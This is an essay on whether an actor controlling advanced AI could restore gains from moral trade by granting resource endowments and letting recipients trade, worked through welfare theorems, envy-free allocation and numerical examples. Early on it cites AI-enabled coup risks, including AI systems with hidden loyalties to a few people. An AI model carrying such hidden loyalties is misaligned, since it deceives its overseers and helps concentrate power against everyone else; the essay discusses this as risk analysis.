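# Initial endowments and free exchange as a way for a dominant AI controller to recover the gains of moral trade

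## The argument and the loss it is meant to repair

People who disagree about right and wrong can still strike bargains that each of them thinks improve the world. Philosophers call such bargains moral trade, and some expect it to matter a great deal to how well the far future goes. If a single actor came to control advanced AI and, through it, nearly all resources, everyone else would have nothing to offer, and the gains from these bargains would disappear. The argument from initial endowments and free exchange holds that this actor could recover the gains without finding out what anyone else values. It would give many parties a share of the resources, which economists call an endowment, and let them trade.

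A *dominant controller* is a person, group or institution whose command of advanced AI lets it decide how almost all resources are used. No such controller exists, and past dictators fell far short because they all needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse. Capable AI would weaken that check. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists three risk factors: leaders of an institution could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, AI systems could have hidden loyalties, and a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest systems. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) attributes the danger to the technology itself. Human labour soon loses its economic value, whoever can spend most on computing has the most intelligence available, and in principle one person could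 control the army and the whole economy. Almost all the resources that anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system, so decisions about who owns them are decisions about "almost everything that will ever happen".

The question here is whether gifts from a willing controller would recover the gains of moral trade. Whether a dominant AI controller would be willing to give anything away is a separate and large question.

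### Moral trade

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the idea in *Moral Trade* (2015) with a story about two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that help the world's poorest people. He eats meat because he finds it a bit more convenient and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. She used to give about $100 a year to such causes and would not have given 1 percent for their sake alone, but the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum. Paul gives up a small convenience and sees several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, though their moral views haven't changed.

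Ord defines moral trade as trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. This excludes two charities swapping a car for a website redesign. Both may do more good as a result, but they trade because they need different things, and would do so even if they agreed about all of ethics. The definition does cover mixed cases, such as Victoria paying a stranger to give up meat, where one side gains morally and the other gains money. Ord calls a moral trade pure when both parties regard the result as morally better. People fear losing the pure kind in the far future, so from here on "moral trade" means an exchange that leaves the world better by each party's own moral view.

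Ord also offers a simple way to see when a trade is available. Each combination of actions open to the two parties is scored by each party's moral view, which makes it a point (c₁, c₂) on a graph. One point is the default, which is what happens if they make no deal. A party will refuse any option that scores lower than the default on its own view, so a trade has to raise at least one score without lowering the other. The best trades are Pareto efficient, meaning that no available change would raise one score without lowering the other. Where the parties end up depends on how they negotiate, and clumsy negotiation can waste much of the possible gain. If no single option beats the default for both, they can often create one by tossing a weighted coin between two projects or adding a side payment.

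Where the default lies depends on what each party holds before bargaining starts, and a dominant controller would change those holdings.

Ord sees trust as the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria needs to know whether Paul is still off meat, which receipts, occasional checks and money in escrow can settle. She also needs to know that he wasn't about to give up meat anyway. Paul himself may not know that, and no contract can settle it. Ord also warns that a moral trade guarantees improvement only by the views of the people who make it. Others may think it makes the world worse, and it might do so according to the objectively correct morality, if there is one. He thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the gains, provided people of all views take part. A controller that chose who received a share would determine whether that condition was met.

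### What a single controller would destroy

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that only a narrow range of possible futures captures most of the value the future could hold. One way to reach such a future would be for most people with power to arrive at the correct moral view and act on it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this will happen. If there are objective moral truths, these truths may seem so strange that people who learn them don't care to follow them. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same view. Even two classical utilitarians, who agree that total happiness is what counts, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

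Trade requires much less agreement, because even a minority that reaches the right view and wants to act on it, conceivably as small as one person in a million, could bargain with everybody else. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people hold common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible summed over everyone. The first group turns the Milky Way into its utopia and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach. Each gets a future close to the best it could have had, without having to persuade the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that partial agreement combined with trade or compromise is the most likely route to a very good future, "but only under the right conditions".

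They list concentrated power among the things that could block the route, because if few people hold power, the correct view is less likely to be among the views those people hold. Ord's graph shows a further loss, which would occur whatever the correct view turned out to be. When one actor decides how everything is used, the default is already the option that scores highest by that actor's values, so no deal can improve on it for that actor. A million people might badly want something that would use up only one of the controller's stars, but they would have nothing to offer in return, since their labour is worthless and the controller owns everything else. (A controller whose wants ran out before its resources did could grant the wish without giving up anything it wanted, but nobody could count on that generosity.) Bargaining early might prevent this. In one scenario in Forethought's *Should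 We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, no deals are made in the run-up to the intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. One major power then pulls ahead, it is too late to negotiate, and the losers get nothing.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, is not sure that rule by one actor would be worse than the alternative. In a comment on MacAskill's 2025 post, Dai asked why AI-enabled coups should be worse in expectation, quoted three reasons MacAskill had given in a podcast, and answered each.

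MacAskill had said that the struggle for absolute power selects for Machiavellian and sadistic people. Dai agreed that this has been true historically, but thought an AI-enabled takeover might require less political manoeuvring and more technical foresight, so the winner's values might be no worse than average, though he has a fairly low opinion of the average. MacAskill had also said that moral progress depends on people arguing with each other and defending their views in public, and that intense concentration of power would end this. Dai expected AI-optimised persuasion to wreck public argument in any case. He added that a ruler wise enough to worry about its own moral progress could deliberately create new mechanisms to support it.

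MacAskill's remaining reason was trade. Most people probably won't converge on the best moral views, so a dictator probably won't hold them either, and "then there's no one else to trade with". Dai replied that this seems to ignore acausal trade, a speculative kind of cooperation between agents who cannot affect each other but can each reason about what the other would do. He worried more that a decentralised, competitive world would derail philosophical progress and so miss opportunities for acausal trade, which he thinks could be vastly more valuable than ordinary trade.

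This seems incomplete as an answer about trade. Acausal trade, if it works at all, would give the controller partners elsewhere in a large universe, but the people living under the controller would still own nothing. Their values would count only if the controller or some distant partner happened to share them. Dai's remark about wise rulers is more useful here. If a ruler can build a substitute for public argument, perhaps it can also build one for a world with many owners, which is roughly the endowment reply.

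### The reply in four premises

Nobody appears to have published the reply as a complete argument, so the version here is a reconstruction. Its pieces come from welfare economics, from the writing on moral trade and from debates about redistribution. The nearest relative in print is probably a toy model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, where an auction held after the intelligence explosion sorts the resources of space among people with different values. In that model, though, many people hold power from the start, and nobody has to hand it to them. For a dominant controller the argument runs:

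1. The controller can assign secure shares of resources to many recipients without knowing what the recipients value.
2. The recipients' values differ in ways that make exchange worthwhile.
3. Once the recipients hold their shares, free exchange captures nearly all of the mutual gains.
4. The result stays good as people and their values change.

The reply is attractive mainly because of premise 1. A controller who tried to satisfy everyone directly would have to learn what everyone wants, and the two utilitarians who cannot agree on the best experiences show how detailed that knowledge would have to be. Some of it doesn't exist yet, since people do not know what they would want after long reflection. Shares avoid this problem, as cash does, by letting holders decide for themselves how to use them. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* likens the choice among schemes for redistribution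 after artificial general intelligence to the question of whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. In that comparison, an endowment that its holder may freely exchange is closer to cash. The endowment must also be secure. If the controller can take a share back, or veto what the holder does with it, then the holder can bargain only with the controller's permission, and the default moves back toward what the controller prefers.

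Premise 2 is about what people value. If every recipient gets an identical share and equally good technology, the usual reason for trade, that one party has coal and another has wheat, disappears. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect differing forecasts, which drive a good deal of trading today, to matter less when everyone has advice from superintelligent AI. Most trade would then have to come from differences in values. Some of these would surely survive. One group may want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. One may prize the solar system while another doesn't care where its galaxies are. Groups may also differ in how long they are willing to wait and how much risk they will bear.

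The size of the gains depends on how much additional resources are worth under these values, as well as on what the values are. Values are *linear* if each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last, so that two galaxies are twice as good as one. They are *satiable* if a limited amount of resources almost fully satisfies them, as with someone who wants a flourishing human civilisation in the Milky Way and cares little about what happens elsewhere. Two sets of values are *resource-compatible* if the same resources can largely satisfy both at once. For example, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might both be happy with a single society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

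One person can value some goods with diminishing returns and others linearly. In the notes to *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill write such a person's utility as U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is self-interested goods, y is altruistic goods, and f rises ever more slowly as x grows. With this utility function, a poor person spends mostly on x, and a very rich person spends almost all additional resources on y.

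People with satiable values and people with linear values make good trading partners, because the first can give up distant galaxies that the second badly want. Gains are harder to find between two people with linear values. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Annie and Bob, who agree that worship is what matters but disagree about which deity to worship. No act of worship serves both of them, so each does about as well keeping their own share as trading with the other. Either would gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, although her outlook is much further from theirs. Premise 2 may therefore be weakest for the people who could put the most resources to use.

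Premise 3 rests on the two welfare theorems and a forecast about technology. The theorems connect competitive markets with Pareto efficient outcomes under conditions that real markets meet only in part. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible and to supply each party with an enormous number of AI delegates looking for deals. Transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and writing and checking agreements, would then be tiny relative to the gains. That would go a long way toward solving the factual half of Ord's trust problem, but it would do less to show whether the other side would have done the same thing unpaid. The forecast also assumes that people will use their contracts to make offers, but the same contracts could make threats credible.

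Premise 4 concerns change over time. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to become more different from one another as some stay human, others enhance themselves, and others upload their minds and redesign them. The date of a bargain also matters. People whose utility has the form f(x) + y, where f levels off, might be nearly content with a bargain struck today, which could supply most of what they want from x. Once they are very rich, what they still want is y, which is linear and much harder to supply. So a division that suited everybody's values at first might suit the same people badly later.

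### Three benchmarks for "recovering" the gains

Whether a controller has recovered the gains depends on which outcome its result is compared with. An invented example helps distinguish the possible comparisons. There are a hundred galaxies of equal size, including the Milky Way. One group, the homebodies, wants the Milky Way for a human utopia and cares about nothing else. Another group, the utilitarians, values every galaxy equally. The controller wants to fill all hundred with monuments to itself.

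A future shaped by the controller's values alone is the lowest benchmark. Both groups get nothing in it, so almost any gift is an improvement. Suppose the controller knows nothing about either group and gives each of them half of every galaxy, keeping nothing for itself (a real controller would surely keep a great deal). Before any trade, each group has 50 percent of what it could want, and all of that improvement comes from the gift. If the homebodies then swap their distant holdings for the other half of the Milky Way, they reach 100 percent and the utilitarians reach 99.

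The demanding benchmark is the division that a planner who knew everyone's values would make. The planner would give the homebodies the Milky Way and the utilitarians the other ninety-nine galaxies, and in this example uninformed gifts followed by trade produce the same division. For Annie and Bob, equal shares would leave each at 50 percent, trade would add nothing, and a planner who weighted them equally could do no better. The outcome can therefore match the planner's whether trade produces a large gain or none.

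Adding up gains across the parties is awkward because, as Ord points out, there is no clear way to average improvements over rival moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest measuring a party's gain by the extra resources it would have needed to do equally well without trade. By that measure the utilitarians gained forty-nine galaxies and the homebodies half of one, yet judged by their own values the homebodies came out slightly ahead. It seems safer to ask how each view fares separately.

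MacAskill's complaint that a dictator has no one to trade with suggests a different comparison, with a world where power was never concentrated. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively favours spreading power relatively widely because this leaves more gains from trade. It is hard to say how good such a world would be. Its people would start from whatever unequal holdings history had left them, and they would keep their own institutions and arguments without needing anyone's permission. But a majority might ban activities that only a minority values, and some groups might use their resources to threaten others. An endowment scheme could do much worse than the planner and still be better than such a world, or it could match the planner's division of galaxies and still lack something that a world of independent owners would have had.

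## What the welfare theorems prove and what the controller must know

When the homebodies swapped their distant galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way, they reached the division an informed planner would have chosen, even though the controller had made the initial gifts without knowing people's preferences. The two welfare theorems, whose modern proofs Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published in 1951, show how far this generalises. The first describes the result of trade from any set of endowments, regardless of what the controller knows. But the controller must know a great deal to use the second theorem to reach a particular outcome.

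### The first welfare theorem

In an exchange economy, each person starts with an endowment of goods, and every good has a price. People can sell what they hold and buy any bundle that costs no more than their endowment is worth. Prices and holdings form a *competitive equilibrium* if everyone has the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and total demand for each good equals the total endowment of it. In symbols, person i has endowment eᵢ and chooses the best bundle xᵢ for which p·xᵢ ≤ p·eᵢ, where p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p. The chosen bundles must satisfy Σxᵢ = Σeᵢ.

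According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if everyone's preferences are locally nonsatiated (Börgers 2021, *Econ 603* lecture notes). Preferences are *locally nonsatiated* if, whatever bundle a person has, the person would prefer some slightly different bundle.

That is the only condition in the statement, but Börgers warns that others are implicit in the set-up. People must take prices as given, so that nobody can move a price by holding back. There must be no externalities, meaning effects on others that no price or agreement takes into account. This condition is the hardest to reconcile with moral views, since people who hold them often care what others do with their shares. Levin (2006), in *General Equilibrium*, adds that markets must exist for all goods and that everyone must be free to use them and face the same prices. He calls such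 assumptions "heroic". The theorem also assumes a fixed list of whose welfare counts, which Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, thinks AI systems will unsettle.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another division of the same stock would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must be getting a bundle they couldn't afford, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If it cost less, then by nonsatiation they could have afforded a bundle slightly better than the new one, and would have bought that instead. The new bundles therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But both sets of bundles come from the same stock, which has only one value at those prices, so the better division cannot exist.

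Nothing in this reasoning depends on anyone knowing what anyone else wants, and that includes whoever handed out the endowments.

### Ten near units and ninety far ones

Suppose a controller divides 10 units of resources near the Sun and 90 far away between two groups, A and B. Group A values each near unit at 10 and each far unit at 1, and group B values every unit at 1. The controller doesn't know these values and gives each group half of everything, which is 5 near units and 45 far ones. A values its share at 95, and B values its share at 50.

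Group A would trade up to 10 far units for a near one, and B would accept anything over 1. At a price of 9 far units per near unit, A trades all its 45 far units for B's 5 near units and ends with the 10 near units, worth 100 to A. B ends with the 90 far units, worth 90 to B. No other price clears the market. At a lower price A would want more near units than B has, and at a higher price some near units would go unsold.

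We can check the proof with these numbers. At a price of 9, the whole stock is worth 180 far units, and each group's final bundle costs 90. Anything A likes better than its bundle costs more than 90, and anything B likes at least as well as its own costs at least 90. An improvement would therefore cost more than the whole stock is worth.

The example also shows why price-taking matters. If A is a single negotiator, it can pretend to care less about being near the Sun and trade as though a near unit were worth only 5 far ones. The price would then fall to 5, and A would finish with 120 and B with 70. Here the pretence only moves gains from B to A, but in larger markets a big owner who limits its trading can leave worthwhile trades undone. Price-taking is a reasonable assumption if A and B each stand for thousands of separate owners, but much less so if they are a few blocs with enormous shares.

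Nonsatiation seems harmless in ordinary economics, but the homebodies violate it. If A wanted exactly 5 near units and had no use for anything else, the equal split would satisfy A completely. If near and far units traded one for one, neither group would have any reason to trade, and the market would be in equilibrium even though 45 far units that B could have used lay idle. The waste would disappear if A cared even slightly about something that far units could buy, or were willing to give them away. Goldstein and Salib, who defend markets and democracy as institutions for the far future in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), doubt that wants ever run out in this way. They point out that even bounded preferences might approach their limit forever without reaching it, so people would still prefer a little more.

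The theorem also doesn't show that an equilibrium exists or how people would find one. In one of Levin's examples no price works, because one person owns all of a good and wants only that good, while the other has none of it and would pay any price for the first small amount. Giving everyone some of every good rules out that case. The same endowments can also lead to several efficient equilibria that divide the gains differently.

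Efficiency is also a very weak requirement. As Levin notes, it can be Pareto efficient for one person to have everything and everyone else nothing. The dominant controller starts in that position, so the theorem gives it no reason to give anything away. An endowment guarantees its recipient a minimum. Nobody has to trade, so A cannot end up below 95 or B below 50, whatever prices emerge.

### The second welfare theorem

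The second welfare theorem is relevant if a controller cares which efficient outcome people reach, but it requires stronger assumptions than the first. For any Pareto efficient allocation, some set of prices and some reassignment of endowments will make it a competitive equilibrium, provided that preferences are continuous, nonsatiated and convex, production is convex, and the allocation gives everyone a positive amount of every good. The hidden conditions of the first theorem also apply.

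Preferences are *convex* if, whenever two bundles are each at least as good as a third, any mixture of the two is also at least as good as the third. Someone who wants one whole galaxy left undisturbed, and sees no value in leaving half of one and half of another undisturbed, does not have convex preferences. For production, convexity rules out increasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Non-convex preferences and increasing returns both seem likely among people planning projects the size of a galaxy.

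The proof constructs the prices geometrically from two sets. The first contains every total stock of goods that would be enough to make someone better off than at the target allocation and nobody worse off. The second contains every total stock that the economy can supply. Because the target is efficient, the sets do not overlap, but they touch at the target. Convexity means that neither set has any dents, so a flat surface fits between them. The tilt of that surface gives the relative prices. At those prices, anything a person prefers to their target bundle costs more than that bundle. So if each person receives an endowment worth exactly as much as their target bundle, they will choose that bundle.

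The requirement that everyone hold some of every good fills a small gap in the last step. Börgers calls his version of it "embarrassingly strong", noting that as a vegetarian he can survive without pork. Group A also violates the requirement, because it ends with no far units, but the numbers here are simple enough to check the prices directly.

Suppose the controller wants A and B to be equally satisfied, meaning that their scores are equal. A should receive only near units, since it values them ten times as much. If A gets n of them, it scores 10n, and B gets everything else and scores 100 − n. The scores are equal when n is about 9.09, and each group then scores about 90.9. The supporting price is one far unit per near unit, because B holds both kinds and values them alike. The simplest way to reach this outcome is to give A 9.09 near units and nothing else. Giving A 9.09 far units would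 also work, since A could swap them one for one. Either way, the controller gets the figure of 9.09 from knowing that A values near units at 10 and B values them at 1.

| Division | A holds | B holds | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no trade | 5 near, 45 far | 5 near, 45 far | 95 | 50 |
| Equal split, then trade | 10 near | 90 far | 100 | 90 |
| Target of equal satisfaction | 9.09 near | 0.91 near, 90 far | 90.9 | 90.9 |

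Börgers observes that a government relying on the second theorem "needs to know a lot". Even perfect knowledge of what people would choose is not enough. If all of A's numbers were three times as large, A would make the same trades, so a controller cannot tell from its choices which scale to compare with B's. The controller could instead measure each group's score as a share of its highest possible score, which is 190 for A and 100 for B. Equal satisfaction would then mean giving A all the near units and about 24.5 far ones, leaving both groups at roughly 65.5 percent. A would get about 34 units in total, compared with about 9 if the controller equalized the raw scores.

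Asking people what they value does not solve the problem either, because they can gain by lying. Suppose there are thousands of owners like A and thousands like B, and a controller gives all of them equal scores based on what they report. An A-type owner who claims to value near units at only 5 will look hard to satisfy and receive about 18 of them, while an honest one gets 9. In a market of that size, the same lie would hardly move the price and would gain the liar almost nothing.

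Börgers's statement of the theorem requires the transfers that adjust people's endowments to be *lump-sum*, which means that they do not depend on anything the recipient chooses. Income taxes are not lump-sum because people can reduce them by working less. Levin adds that the redistribution may have to be very large, which limits the theorem's practical use. A dominant controller is better placed than any government on both counts, since it already owns nearly everything and can hand out shares before anybody acts. But if shares depend on what people tell the controller, the transfers are no longer lump-sum, because people choose what to say.

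### Aiming at equal resources

A controller that cannot compare different people's satisfaction can aim for equal resources instead. Economists have a well-developed version of this goal called *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, in *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, explain it with food banks sharing a donation. Each food bank receives the same amount of artificial currency, and prices settle at a level where the donation is enough to give every food bank the bundle it likes best among those it can afford.

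In 1967, Duncan Foley proposed a test of fairness that does not compare one person's satisfaction with another's: an allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have somebody else's bundle than their own. Hal Varian's *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974) defines an allocation as fair if it is both envy-free and efficient. Equal incomes produce both properties. Nobody envies anyone else, because everyone could have afforded anyone else's bundle and chose not to buy it, and the allocation is efficient by the first welfare theorem.

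The equal split between A and B is an example of this, because identical endowments are worth the same at any price. After trade, A values B's 90 far units at 90 and its own bundle at 100, while B values A's 10 near units at 10, so neither wants to swap. The target of equal satisfaction fails the same test, because A would value B's bundle at about 99 and its own at 90.9, and so would envy B although their scores are equal.

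Market prices also protect against a mistake that an uninformed controller could easily make. Suppose it treats all hundred units as alike and gives 50 to each group. If A happens to get all the near units, no worthwhile trade exists, and the scores stay at 140 for A and 50 for B. If B gets them all, A buys them, and the scores are 100 for A and 90 for B. Both results are efficient, and both began with shares the controller considered equal. Giving everyone the same budget and letting prices form removes this luck, because whoever takes the near units pays what they are worth to others.

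Philosophers met the same idea through Ronald Dworkin, who argued in 1981 that egalitarians should equalise resources rather than welfare. In his example, shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island want to divide everything on it equally. Each receives the same number of clamshells to bid with in an auction, and the resulting division is equal if nobody would swap their bundle for anyone else's. The *Editors' Note* to Varian's assessment of Dworkin's essay points out that this ideal relies heavily on the economists' concept of envy-free allocations. Dworkin's own contribution was to argue that an equal share cannot be specified without a market. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain that the value of what one person takes should reflect its opportunity cost to the others who go without it, and that competing bids reveal this cost.

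Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, objects that Dworkin misunderstood the mechanism, because envy-freeness has no conceptual connection to the auction, and that he drew practical conclusions without appreciating how idealised the auction's conditions are. Heath seems right about the first point. Identical slices of the whole island would be envy-free without an auction, and an auction among bidders with unequal purses would usually produce envy. Equal purses prevent envy, and trade makes the result efficient. This helps the controller, because the part it must get right, equal purses, is the simple one.

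A goal stated in resources, however, does not guarantee that people do well by their own values. After trade, A has 53 percent of the most it could have had and B has 90 percent. Such a goal also leaves out differences in what people need. Dworkin's view, as summarised in *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), was that shares should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", where "endowment" means a person's natural abilities and not, as here, their starting resources. Someone who chooses to consume early may end up with less, but nobody should have less because of a disability. Dworkin added an insurance scheme to deal with this, but a controller that copied it would again need information about individuals. Differences in need could be much larger if some recipients were minds running on computers that needed very little energy, while others had human bodies to keep alive.

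### Whether a planner could know enough

The argument so far shows that the controller need not know people's values if it is content with efficiency and equal budgets. Friedrich Hayek's work is often cited for the stronger claim that no central authority could know enough to allocate resources well itself. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek 1945) argues that the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if someone had all the data, but that the data are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". They exist as scattered and often contradictory fragments. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and someone else knows of an idle machine. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central authority, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in location and quality, as the controller did when it counted near and far units alike.

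Hayek uses tin to illustrate how prices replace such knowledge. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source has dried up. Its users do not need to know which. The price rises, they use less, some switch to substitutes, and the prices of the substitutes change in turn. Similarly, group B need not know that A wants to live near the Sun, only that a near unit now trades for 9 far ones. Hayek also thought that even one mind with all the facts would have to attach something like prices to each resource, because it could not work through every consequence each time something changed.

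Most of Hayek's cases concern production, and powerful AI weakens those more than it weakens his point about knowledge of what people value. Goldstein and Salib accept that computers can increasingly *aggregate* information. They are more doubtful about *eliciting* it, because much of what matters is tacit and people reveal it only by choosing among real products at real prices. On a stronger view, which they trace to Hayek's later work, the information does not exist until someone makes the choice. This view would fit moral trade well, since people who have never owned a galaxy may not have settled what they would give up for a second one.

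Goldstein and Salib then argue that a planner would have no advantage even without these problems. They imagine a world where innovation has run out and a superintelligent AI has all the information it needs and wants only to maximise social welfare. By the first welfare theorem, the market is already Pareto efficient, and by the second, lump-sum transfers can bring about any distribution the planner might prefer. They conclude that the planner "could not, even in principle, produce a better outcome". At most, the planner might be cheaper to run, but they expect the costs of using markets to be very low by then. They add that policy cannot assume a perfect AI overlord.

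This argument establishes a tie between a planner and an efficient market. The planner can't make everyone better off than the market does, but it can choose among efficient outcomes, and the market reaches the planner's choice only if someone sets the endowments accordingly. In the example, a planner that wanted 90.9 for each group could simply allocate it, while a market could match that result only if someone who already knew the number 9.09 had set the starting shares. The tie also depends on there being no market failure. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this, and they rely on taxes, liability rules and falling bargaining costs to repair failures. Here they appeal to the Coase theorem, according to which parties who can bargain for free will reach an efficient outcome. They also concede that welfare in the theorems means the satisfaction of preferences. A hedonist, for whom only pleasure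 matters, has no particular reason to value an efficient outcome.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the case for central control in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They take Hayek's argument to rest on two facts that AI is changing: local knowledge cannot be passed on, and no single mind can process much of it. A shopkeeper once knew best which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now detect the same pattern in sales data at headquarters.

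Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, all of whom put effort into a joint business. Owning an asset gives a manager something to fall back on if the parties separate, and so strengthens the incentive to invest. A number λ, at least 1, measures how much central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort. Another number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value the manager could achieve alone. The part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the assets and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership is therefore better whenever λ > 1 + 3α. (Headquarters has stronger incentives under central ownership too, so it can also win in other cases.)

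If local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, headquarters gets no coordination gain from owning an asset whose manager has walked away. In that case local ownership is always better, which is Hayek's conclusion. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the inequality applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also derive a version for N managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K assets, in which central ownership wins if

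λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 managers and α at 0.2, coordination must multiply value by a factor of about 12 if headquarters can follow 10 assets, but only about 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

This is persuasive as a forecast about firms, but the model applies less well to moral trade because its parties produce a single output, measured on one scale, and then divide it. Annie and Bob, who worship different deities, have no such output. With more data about them, a controller could learn precisely how much each wants, but not how many galaxies each should have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list preferences, especially unusual ones, among the kinds of knowledge that machines may always struggle to learn perfectly. They expect such exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but they also note that people may want to make some decisions themselves however good the machines become.

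Simulations have not settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a computational planner with two simulated markets in artificial economies with 150 sectors. The planner saw only noisy data on demand, but its mean welfare loss in the main runs was 0.102, against 0.268 for the better market. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. The planner could use the table of which industries supply which, but the firms could not, and about 41 percent of sectors in a typical run had no firm. The results also have limited bearing on the present question because the program generated people's demands and the weights on each kind of welfare loss, so the planner never had to discover what anyone cared about.

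Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, come closer to testing that ability. They asked language models to infer what residents wanted from written comments or background data, without seeing votes, and to divide a public budget among projects accordingly. They compared the results with allocations based on the real votes. A controller with good models of people would do roughly the same, and this approach depends on having some real choices to check the models against.

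It seems unwise to rest the case for endowments on the claim that a planner could never know people's valuations. Even *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which sets out in formal logic the school of thought behind the original attack on central planning, does not rule out a planner who knows every valuation. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu allowed in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023) that AI could in theory make central planning work, though he thought that even benign centralisation would have economic and political drawbacks.

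Better models of people also help those who hold endowments, since an AI system that can predict what A would want after long reflection could advise A on its trades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a related point about firms: AI can favor local over central decisions if what headquarters knows becomes transferable to local managers. Advice is safer than an imposed allocation because the holder can reject it after noticing a mistake.

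A controller with imperfect models could also do both, using its predictions to choose the endowments and then letting people trade. Trade can correct the controller's mistake if it gives people the wrong things, but not if it gives them too little. Suppose the controller aims at equal satisfaction but confuses the two groups' preferences, so it gives B 9.09 near units and A everything else. If it forbids trade, A's score is 99 and B's is 9. If it allows trade, A will give B about 9.9 far units for each near unit, and the scores become 100 and 90, which recovers nearly all of the loss. Now suppose the controller knows which group likes near units but takes A's value for them to be 20 when it is 10. It will give A only 4.76 near units, so A's true score is 48 and B's is 95. No trade would benefit both groups, so the division stays as it is.

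## How large the gains are and who must hold a share

Trade could undo the controller's mix-up between groups A and B because the two groups value near units so differently. Every gain from exchange depends on such a difference. It is enormous between some pairs of moral views and almost absent between others, including some of the views with the most at stake in distant galaxies.

### Where the gains come from

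Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so continuing the race is worth 50 to each.

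The two sides could make a deal instead. The welfarists would remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species, and add lifelike robot animals and simulations in which nothing suffers. The ecologists care more about variety and majestic animals than about numbers, so they might rate this at about 60 percent of a complete victory. Both sides would have 60 percent for certain instead of an expected 50 percent. Tomasik expects gains like this whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites, because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first and give way on the rest.

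In Tomasik's account, two sides bargain before either has won the race, and each side's share of the compromise roughly matches its chance of winning. Once a dominant controller has won, nobody else has a chance of winning to trade away, so an endowment takes the place of that chance. Suppose the controller gave each side half of the world's wild land, which would be worth 50 to each if they kept to their own halves. They could still reach 60 each by agreeing which animals to keep across both halves. But a side that received a tenth of the land would start from about 10, however strongly it felt.

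Views with linear values can also gain from trade when they need different resources. In another of Tomasik's examples, one faction wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another wants to run as many happy minds as possible. The first needs planets with iron and carbon for steel, and the second needs stars for energy, so both gain by swapping planets for stars. Linear views gain little from each other only when they want to use the same matter for different things.

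Differences over where resources are used could produce much larger gains. Nardo's *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates mundane values, such as raising children and enjoying weekends, from exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values are mostly satiable and concern the region near Earth in the near future. Exotic values are linear in resources and do not depend on where or when things happen. If the nearest 1 percent of resources goes to mundane values and the other 99 percent to exotic ones, each set of values is about 99 percent satisfied.

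Nardo works through a case in which the mundane side values near resources a hundred times as much as far ones, and the exotic side does the reverse. Let x be the fraction of near resources that goes to exotic values and y the fraction of far resources. The mundane side scores 100(1 − x) + (1 − y), and the exotic side scores x + 100y. If both kinds of resource are split equally, each side scores 50.5. If the mundane side gets everything near and the exotic side gets everything far, each scores 100. Two standard theories of bargaining lead to this second division. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's equalises their proportional gains. A competitive market also leads to it, just as it gave group A every near unit and group B every far one.

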